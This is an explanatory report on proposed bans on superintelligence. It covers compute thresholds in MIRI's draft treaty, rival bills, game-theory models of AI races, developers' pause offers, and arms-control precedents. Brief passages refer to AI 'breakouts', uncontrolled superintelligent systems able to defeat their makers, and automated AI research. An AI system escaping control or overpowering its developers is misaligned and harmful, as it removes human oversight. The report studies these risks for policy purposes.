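Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. A developer can, however, calculate the training compute in advance. Their treaty therefore sets these limits:

| Type of training | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal only with approval and monitoring |
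| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal without a special exemption |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal without a special exemption |

For a training run in the middle band, the developer would have to give inspectors access to all the training code and data and use only methods from an approved list. The run could start once American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both agreed in writing. The treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

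The upper limit is very low by current standards. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its maximum speed would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, partly because the weights of many are public and no government could recall them.

The treaty's cap of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites is meant to stop anyone from evading the limits on training. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden cluster of that size would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level that requires approval, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, the forbidden level. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic,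 which the chips perform twice as fast.

A hundred such clusters working together could reach the forbidden level in 18 days. The treaty therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a task. It also caps each cluster's total memory, to make it harder to spread illegal training over many small sites.

### Four hard cases

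The table applies the three texts to systems near the edge of a ban.

| System | American bill | British bill | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model of late 2026 | Probably illegal | Probably legal to run, but often illegal to improve | Legal to run if it predates the treaty; illegal to train a new one |
| Superhuman system for proteins | Legal unless it has a precursor trait | Legal while scientists direct it | Legal, though a very large run needs an exemption |
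| Large team of ordinary agents | Unclear | Unclear | Outside the training limits |
| Model that is dangerous only with added tools | Illegal if the change is easy | Depends on intent or recklessness | Outside the training limits |

The texts differ greatly in how they treat existing AI, such as GPT-6 Astra, which has hacking abilities. The American bill would probably make it illegal even to possess this model. The British bill would let OpenAI keep running it unless a court decided that it could already defeat the authorities, but would forbid OpenAI from improving its hacking abilities.

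A system that designs proteins better than any biologist is superhuman in only one field, so it does not meet the American standard, which requires a broad range of tasks. It could still be illegal if it helped someone design a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues explicitly allow research on applications such as drug discovery, and their technical body could exempt medical technology from the training limits.

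A thousand copies of an ordinary model might together do what no single copy could. All three texts define superintelligence as a kind of AI system, but they don't settle whether a group of copies working together counts as one system. ControlAI evidently considered the problem, since its bill would require ministers to report each year on capabilities that become more dangerous in combination. MIRI's training limits don't address it, because running another copy requires no training.

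Tools raise a similar difficulty, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once someone connects it to a laboratory robot. The American wording on easy modification covers this case, but could make the original developer liable for what a customer adds. Under MIRI's treaty, connecting a tool does not count as training because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so only the general prohibition in Article I could apply.

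### How the thresholds erode

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now will match one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The table also shows the effect of using Epoch AI's more recent best guess of tenfold and MIRI's estimate of sixtyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ run in two years | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches Grok 4 | Time until an equally strict limit is 10²² |
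|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.7 years | 2 years |
| Sixtyfold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

The last column matters most for enforcement. Once the forbidden level falls to 10²² FLOP, 16 unmonitored chips can reach it in 18 days, so the limit on chips no longer gives inspectors much time.

A compute ceiling of 10²⁴ is already less strict than when it was first proposed. Miotti (2023) proposed it in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, with a review at least once a year because better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues chose the same figure in 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an equally strict ceiling would by then have been about 10²³. Miotti would also have banned possessing or using models above the ceiling, whereas Scher and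 colleagues would let people keep running old ones.

Under MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either country could restore the higher limit by withholding consent. Steady erosion of a threshold would give them some warning, but a single invention can have the same effect all at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years of progress at the threefold rate.

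### Reasoning at run time and AI-run research

A threshold for training compute works best if a model's abilities are largely fixed once training ends. Since OpenAI's o-series models, developers have also improved results by letting a model reason at length before it answers. The compute used for this reasoning does not count towards MIRI's thresholds. At 40% utilisation, a site with 100,000 H100s performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. Under the treaty, its owner could use all of those operations to run an old model, but a training run of that size would be illegal.

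The treaty restricts the training that makes models good at reasoning. This usually involves reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and software adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that worked. Making the attempts is a form of inference and can take much of the compute. Negotiators would have to state that this compute counts towards the limit, or developers might report only the compute used to adjust the weights.

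AI-run research is a bigger problem for the treaty. If existing models can discover better training methods, running them erodes the thresholds faster. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence this way. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were producing more research output than its human researchers. A treaty signed now would therefore need to limit both training and the use of existing models.

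ControlAI's bill already contains such a limit, because it would make automated AI research a crime in itself. Casar wants a similar limit in the new Congress and, according to Reason, has proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. His existing bill uses that term once, without defining it.

### Which research would be illegal

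Article VIII of MIRI's treaty covers research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and decentralised training that could escape monitoring. It also covers advances in AI chip design and manufacture, since more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or as controlled, which means that governments monitor it. Funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research would also be illegal.

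The restrictions could extend beyond today's machine learning. Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired AI as one field the treaty might have to cover if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A ban on machine learning alone could encourage researchers to look for another route to it.

Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities. But researchers often cannot tell in advance whether their work will do so. The transformer, now the basis of general-purpose language models, was introduced by Google researchers in a 2017 paper about machine translation. A regulator applying Article VIII at the time could easily have approved the work as a translation project. To avoid missing similar advances, regulators would have to restrict a great deal of research that turned out to be harmless.

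American law has a precedent for restricting AI research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen produces it. Scher and colleagues note that the courts have never settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Restrictions on AI research would face the same constitutional question, and private companies would already have much of the restricted knowledge.

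## Why states and companies would break a ban

Even a well-drafted ban will fail if its members expect to gain by breaking it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that this would happen to any treaty on superintelligence. He thought "breakout" was too easy, because a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes and disputes his argument. Who is right depends largely on how dangerous each side in the race believes it to be.

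### An illustration with two players

Suppose two rivals, either states or companies, must each choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. The scores here are illustrative. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one side succeeds, it scores 10 and its rival, which it can now dominate, scores −10. If the winner loses control of its system, both sides lose 100 points in the resulting disaster. The probability of disaster is d if one side races and e if both do, and e is higher than d because rivals who are both racing neglect safety to stay ahead.

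A side that races alone can expect 10(1 − d) − 100d, and a side that holds back alone can expect −10(1 − d) − 100d. If both race with equal chances of winning, the possible gain and loss cancel, and each side can expect −100e.

| Beliefs about risk | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.02, e = 0.05 | 7.8 | −11.8 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| d = 0.15, e = 0.20 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 | Assurance game |
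| d = 0.15, e = 0.30 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −30 | Restraint is always best |

At the lowest risk, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. A side that races scores 7.8 instead of 0 if the other doesn't race, and −5 instead of −11.8 if the other does. Both therefore race and score −5, although each would score 0 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

With d at 0.15 and e at 0.20, racing alone scores −6.5, so a side that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. But if the rival races, joining in is slightly better than being left behind. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a coordination game or a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. If e rises to 0.30, joining a race is worse than letting the rival race alone, so neither side needs assurance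 about the other to hold back.

Racing alone stops being worthwhile once d exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. More generally, the essay shows that if disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + k), which is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay partly replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who claimed that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By this rule, he would be right only if winning were at least as good as disaster is bad. One reader of the essay pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from ageing might well value winning that highly.

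Two studies from the research organisation RAND reach similar conclusions using different methods. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development of AGI. Accelerating makes a country more likely to come first but imposes a shared risk on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by the advantage of being first over second, exceeds the harm from that risk. For example, if accelerating raises a country's chance from 50% to 80% and being first is worth 20 more than being second, the gain from accelerating is 6. If the harm from the shared risk is above 6, the game becomes an assurance game.

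In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, even though both economies would grow most if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

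### When the two sides disagree about the risk

In these models, both sides usually have the same beliefs, but real governments may not. Suppose one side believes the figures in the first row of the table and its rival believes those in the second. The first side is less worried and will race whatever its rival does. The worried side would gladly hold back, but if it knows its rival will race, it will race too, because it prefers −20 to −23.5. If the worried side believes the third row instead, it holds back and its rival races alone. Either way, the side that sees less danger decides whether there is a race. A government that wants a ban may therefore gain more by changing its rival's estimate of the risk than by improving its own.

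Even two worried sides can end up racing if they doubt each other. With the figures in the second row, a side does better by holding back only if it sees at least a 35% chance that its rival will hold back too. That is a modest requirement, but a government that hears its rival promise to win the race may put the chance lower.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why the United States and China could easily misjudge each other. Rivals cannot count AI as they count missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so they may disagree about who is ahead. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Yet the paper concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.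 If this is right, American talk of a race could push China into one.

A gap in capability can have the same effect as a gap in beliefs. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard that each either pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing side wins. They measure the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply the following:

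- If catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above 8.9 times, both pause whatever the other does.

The laggard can have reason to race even when the leader does not. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides raced or both paused. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. When catastrophe would be about 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". In that case, a promise by the leading country to stop would not end the race, because its pause improves the laggard's odds.

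A "pause" in this model is milder than a ban. A side that pauses can still build superintelligence, only more slowly and with no risk of catastrophe. Under a ban, it would have to give up superintelligence altogether, so the temptation to cheat could be greater than the model's thresholds suggest.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more stable. They cite the 2023 open letters, that year's British summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several countries then founded. Most of that evidence predates the current American administration, which Rendall and colleagues quote as being determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The breakouts of 2026 may have changed more minds in Washington, but a government gives up far less by founding a safety institute than by forgoing superintelligence.

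### How likely detection must be

If governments believe the risk is low, a ban has to make cheating unprofitable. In the first row of the table, a side that secretly races while its rival holds back expects to gain 7.8. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching the cheat in time to stop it, and that the cheat then pays a penalty c. The penalty could be lost trade, for example, or the sabotage of other facilities. Cheating is worth (1 − q) × 7.8 − q × c, which is zero or less when

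q ≥ 7.8 / (7.8 + c).

If the penalty equals the prize of 7.8, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the penalty is only 2.6, the chance must be 75%. If a cheat would lose only the project, inspectors would have to catch every cheat, since even a small chance of success would be worth trying for. A penalty of about 70 would reduce the required chance to 10%, but a cheat might not believe that other states would impose it, particularly on a nuclear power.

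In an assurance game, by contrast, each side does worse by cheating than by complying if the other side complies, so neither needs a penalty to deter it. Inspections then mainly reassure each side that the other is complying.

Detection helps only if it comes before the cheater finishes. An embargo that begins after a state has a working superintelligence may come too late to hurt it. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project. They would catch a year-long project 72% of the time, which is enough to deter cheating if the penalty equals the prize, but a six-month project only 47% of the time, which is not quite enough. If other states then need two months to agree on a response and stop the work, inspectors must find the year-long project within ten months, and their chance of doing so is 65%.

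Better algorithms give inspectors less time to detect a secret run. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds in a year, a run that would have taken twelve months takes four on the same chips. The same inspectors would have only a 34% chance of catching it. A ban could therefore become easier to break even if inspections stayed the same.

States often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again. If one cheats today, the other can retaliate by withholding cooperation for years. Abraham and colleagues show why this works less well for AGI. In their repeated game, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. The game also has interim payoffs, such as profits from ordinary AI products. If the chance of AGI in each round is 1%, the temptation to come first counts for about a hundredth as much as the interim payoffs, and if it is 50%, the two count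 equally. Threats of retaliation are therefore most useful while AGI seems far away, and if states wait for clearer signs of danger, such threats may no longer deter anyone.

States and companies could also gain in the short term from breaking a ban. Investors reward companies that release better models each year, and governments want the economic growth. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Governments also answer to voters and donors. Roussel and colleagues note that a president facing an election in four years may choose differently from a nation that considers only its long-term survival.

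### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

An early model of an AI race has an uncomfortable implication for transparency. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

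Teams also differ in "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues work out the level of safety at which no team would gain by changing its own choice. The table applies their formulas to a race in which capability ranges from 0 to 2, so differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as cutting corners.

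| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are fully careful, because a little less safety is unlikely to decide the race. Once everyone's capability is public, the leader can see exactly how careful it can be and still win. At an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead over the next team, so a leader ahead by 0.1 accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

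The danger falls when there is less enmity between teams and, in most conditions, when there are fewer teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour joint projects and measures that build trust. They also find that public knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge, though it can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

Real developers publish their AI systems' scores on common tests, so they probably resemble the teams in the model that know everyone's capability. Every team in the model is trying to build the AI and none can agree to stop, so the result doesn't show that inspections under a ban would be a mistake. But if inspectors revealed how close each side was to success and the ban later collapsed, two equal rivals could be left with strong reason to rush. Inspectors would do better to confirm that a state is complying without revealing how advanced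 its research is.

The model also assumes that disaster is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption, since human extinction could be far worse for a state than any rival's victory. That change makes it possible for a pause to be in a state's own interest.

### A race that undermines its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

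The first danger is war. If a project threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong reason to attack it before it succeeded. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but data centres, energy use and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Spies might also steal the model's weights, as Soviet spies stole information from the original Manhattan Project, and erase the American lead at little expense to China. If the spying failed, China would have more reason to use force. China might accept the project peacefully if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

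A system able to defeat every army would threaten its own makers if they could not control it. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, since slow progress would let other states catch up or intervene. But rapid progress leaves researchers less time to develop and test methods of control.

Scher and colleagues warn that even if a state avoided war and kept control of its superintelligent AI, that control would belong to a few people. An American project could therefore end the democracy it was meant to defend.

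Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game in which both sides would much prefer joint restraint. They think verification need not be perfect, because the benefits of restraint are so large. But they assume that a state considers domination by a rival as bad as extinction, which makes trust harder. If being dominated counted as −100 instead of −10 in the second row of the table above, holding back alone would score −100 and both racing −56. Each side would then have to be 87% sure that its rival would hold back, up from 35%. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race might also cause a war, which would make racing almost as bad as being dominated. If that lowered the score for both racing to −95, each side would only have to be about 43% sure.

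A state may abandon restraint if it expects a rival to build superintelligence first. In one example, a state on the verge of superintelligence sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the system and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. It considers every result of China building the system as bad as losing control, so it races to halve the risk of the worst outcome. The state would prefer to wait only if a treaty lowered the perceived chance of Chinese cheating to below 10%.

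Some critics reject the assumption that the first to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, coming second would be less disastrous and the main reason for racing would be weaker, though other gains, such as economic growth, would remain.

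### What developers have offered

Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale, but a government can impose the same rule on all the companies in its territory. Until it does, they can only coordinate voluntarily. Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that a developer that finds a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model should stop work on that model and similar ones and notify its competitors, which would also stop. Work would resume only after the developers had analysed the ability and put adequate precautions in place.

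Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor that tests everyone's models, and a legal duty to pause. Without a law or a contract, the scheme would depend on goodwill. An agreement between competitors to stop work could also violate antitrust law, though an independent auditor might reduce that problem.

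In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if the means of verification existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because whoever continues could inherit the lead. It also argues that a pause by one company would mostly just change who is in front.

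This is how a player in an assurance game would behave. However, "expect" is weaker than a promise. The condition also covers every leading developer in every country, so any one of them could release Anthropic from its offer by refusing. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause needs rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Nobody has yet agreed on such rules, so the offer does not restrict Anthropic for now.

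"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' petition of July 2026, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". That was less than some headlines suggested. The 1,224 signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

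OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 10% of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind laboratory (about 2%). Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX's AI division was conspicuously missing. Its absence matters because Anthropic's offer depends on every developer near the frontier taking part.

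Mowshowitz called the petition the most important open letter in years, and thought it needed cautious wording to get so many signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording hid the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, the authorities would close it at once. The petition is good evidence that many insiders want a way out of the race, but weaker evidence that their employers would take one, because signing it didn't require any company to give anything up.

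OpenAI has paused its model training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the pause, Axios reported. The pause shows that a developer can halt training when it sees a reason to, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would obey a ban lasting years. A company that stops after such a breach may be protecting itself from a more expensive accident, and it decides for itself when to start again.

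### Whom a pause would favour

Many critics suspect that the companies calling for a slowdown want to protect their own position. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary by five researchers in Shanghai, points to the timing of Anthropic's call. Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on 1 June, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. It called for a pause mechanism three days later, and on 9 June it released two more powerful models. The Fudan researchers add that the figures Anthropic gave to show the danger also advertised its technical lead to investors.

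Anthropic reportedly faced similar suspicions in the United States. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused the company of seeking government intervention to protect itself from cheaper open-source competitors. The analyst Holger Mueller asked whether it wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or to gain time for its own development. Sam Altman had earlier described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected to the evidence itself, which he thought showed only that programmers were working faster with AI under human supervision.

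The warning could be true even if the motive behind it were selfish, and some of the critics have since moved closer to Anthropic's position. By the end of July, Altman was saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition. This weakens the charge that the idea serves only Anthropic, though critics can still object that a pause would favor all the current leaders at the expense of newcomers.

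The Fudan researchers also doubt that states would agree. They argue that major powers treat AI as essential to their security and that no state is inclined to limit itself voluntarily. They find Anthropic a particularly unconvincing advocate because it works closely with the American security services. They cite a *Financial Times* report that it sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use its Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. They also note that Anthropic's two refusals, to support mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect people in the United States. The commentary represents one university centre, not the Chinese government, but a Chinese official who shared its view would see an American pause proposal as an attempt to preserve an American lead.

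Such a belief could be enough to break a ban even if both sides took the risk seriously. In the illustration, both sides score 0 for holding back, which assumes they start level. But a side that is behind may see a ban that keeps it there as a defeat. With d at 0.15, racing alone scores −6.5, so a side that valued permanent second place at −8 would cheat even if it fully trusted the leader to comply. Giving it access to the leader's existing models, or a share of the income from them, might make second place acceptable.

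## What earlier bans on technologies achieved

Governments and scientists have often tried to stop a technology that offered someone an advantage. Some of these bans have held for decades. One failed before anyone signed it, and the Soviet Union broke another on a huge scale while publicly supporting it. Six features account for much of the difference:

- the military or commercial value that each party gives up
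- how easily outsiders notice a violation
- whether a few suppliers control the inputs
- whether an acceptable substitute exists
- whether anyone has the right and the means to check compliance
- whether the parties agree that the technology would harm them

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it had about nine. That June Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new United Nations commission, presented a plan to give them up. He warned the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under the plan, which Williams calls revolutionary, an international authority would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself.

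Baruch had adapted an earlier American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history. He added penalties that no great power could veto. He also wanted the controls in place before the United States gave up its bombs, whereas the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained, and the vote meant little without its consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

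*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, to the emerging Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The Fudan researchers are suspicious of Anthropic's pause proposal for a very similar reason.

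A ban on superintelligence would be easier to negotiate in one respect, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and no state would have to trust another to destroy one. But the leading country would have the best models and the most chips, and its rivals might object to a rule that preserved this lead.

The Baruch Plan also shows how quickly political limits can move. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the years from 1944 to 1951, when leading politicians seriously discussed giving an international body control over the most powerful weapon in the world. The idea would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. But those politicians had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that future technologies may not cause such visible harm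 before governments have to act. The AI breakouts of 2026 alarmed many people, but did nothing like the harm done at Hiroshima.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed, partly because it required much less of the great powers. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, though they promised to pursue disarmament. All other members gave up the right to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to one study in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

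In 1963, when four states had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have it during the 1970s. Nine states have it now, with about 12,187 warheads between them, according to *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Four of the nine are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

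It is hard to know how much of this success is due to the treaty. Kennedy was giving a warning, not a careful forecast, and many states that could have built a bomb relied on American or Soviet protection instead. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Only ten states, including South Africa, have built a bomb, so at least two-thirds of these programmes stopped before producing one, some because of cost, domestic politics or pressure from an ally.

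Inspectors also missed a great deal at first. Iraq was a member in good standing when it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors checked the material that Iraq had declared and had little authority to look for anything else. They discovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but accepting it is voluntary. Libya also had a secret programme, which it gave up in 2003.

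Iran shows how a state can stay in the nuclear treaty while keeping inspectors away from its most important sites. It restricted inspections after American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. In November 2026 the IAEA had access only to the Bushehr power plant and could not verify Iran's nuclear material, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. Iran's foreign ministry said that Iran remained committed to the treaty. Two weeks later, the head of parliament's national security committee said that members would quickly pass a law to leave it if the leadership decided to do so, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

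The treaty is under strain in other ways too. Its 191 members ended their review conference in May 2026 without an agreed statement, the third failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty's obligations remain in force. SIPRI thinks the system of limits on the great powers' own arsenals has collapsed altogether.

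Still, the NPT is good evidence that states can keep a very valuable military technology rare for more than half a century. It helps that making a bomb takes time and requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to produce. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement between rivals holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. North Korea took almost four years to test a bomb after announcing that it would leave the NPT. But a state that already had a large data centre could start a forbidden training run the day it left an AI treaty, and might finish within months.

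### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans an entire class of weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it had a large nuclear arsenal and saw little military use for them.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By some estimates, the programme employed as many as 60,000 people at its height. It prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The West learned the scale of the programme from scientists who defected in 1989 and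 1992. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted its existence in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

This is the worst precedent for a ban that relies on trust. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the convention as its main case study of the problem and warns that agreements without credible verification may add little to anyone's security. The Soviet case also gives reason to doubt that a large secret project would soon leak. Tens of thousands of people kept the Soviet project largely hidden for almost two decades, though they lived in a closed society where talking was extremely dangerous. Many of them believed that the Americans were cheating too, and in an assurance game that belief is a sufficient reason to cheat.

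A vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant, so even inspections might not have exposed the programme. Members of the convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies would have similar secrets to protect. Their data centres would also be hard to inspect, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

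### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and, unlike the biological convention, provides for inspections. Members must declare their stockpiles and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also visit ordinary chemical plants. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the convention and the NPT as the strongest precedents for binding limits on AI, because both combine legal duties with technical inspections.

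By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Most belonged to two rivals, Russia and the United States. Both finished years after the final deadline of 2012, but they did destroy weapons that their armies had spent decades preparing to use. The sacrifice was limited, because soldiers can protect themselves against gas with masks and suits, the wind can blow it back on the attacker, and both countries had nuclear weapons.

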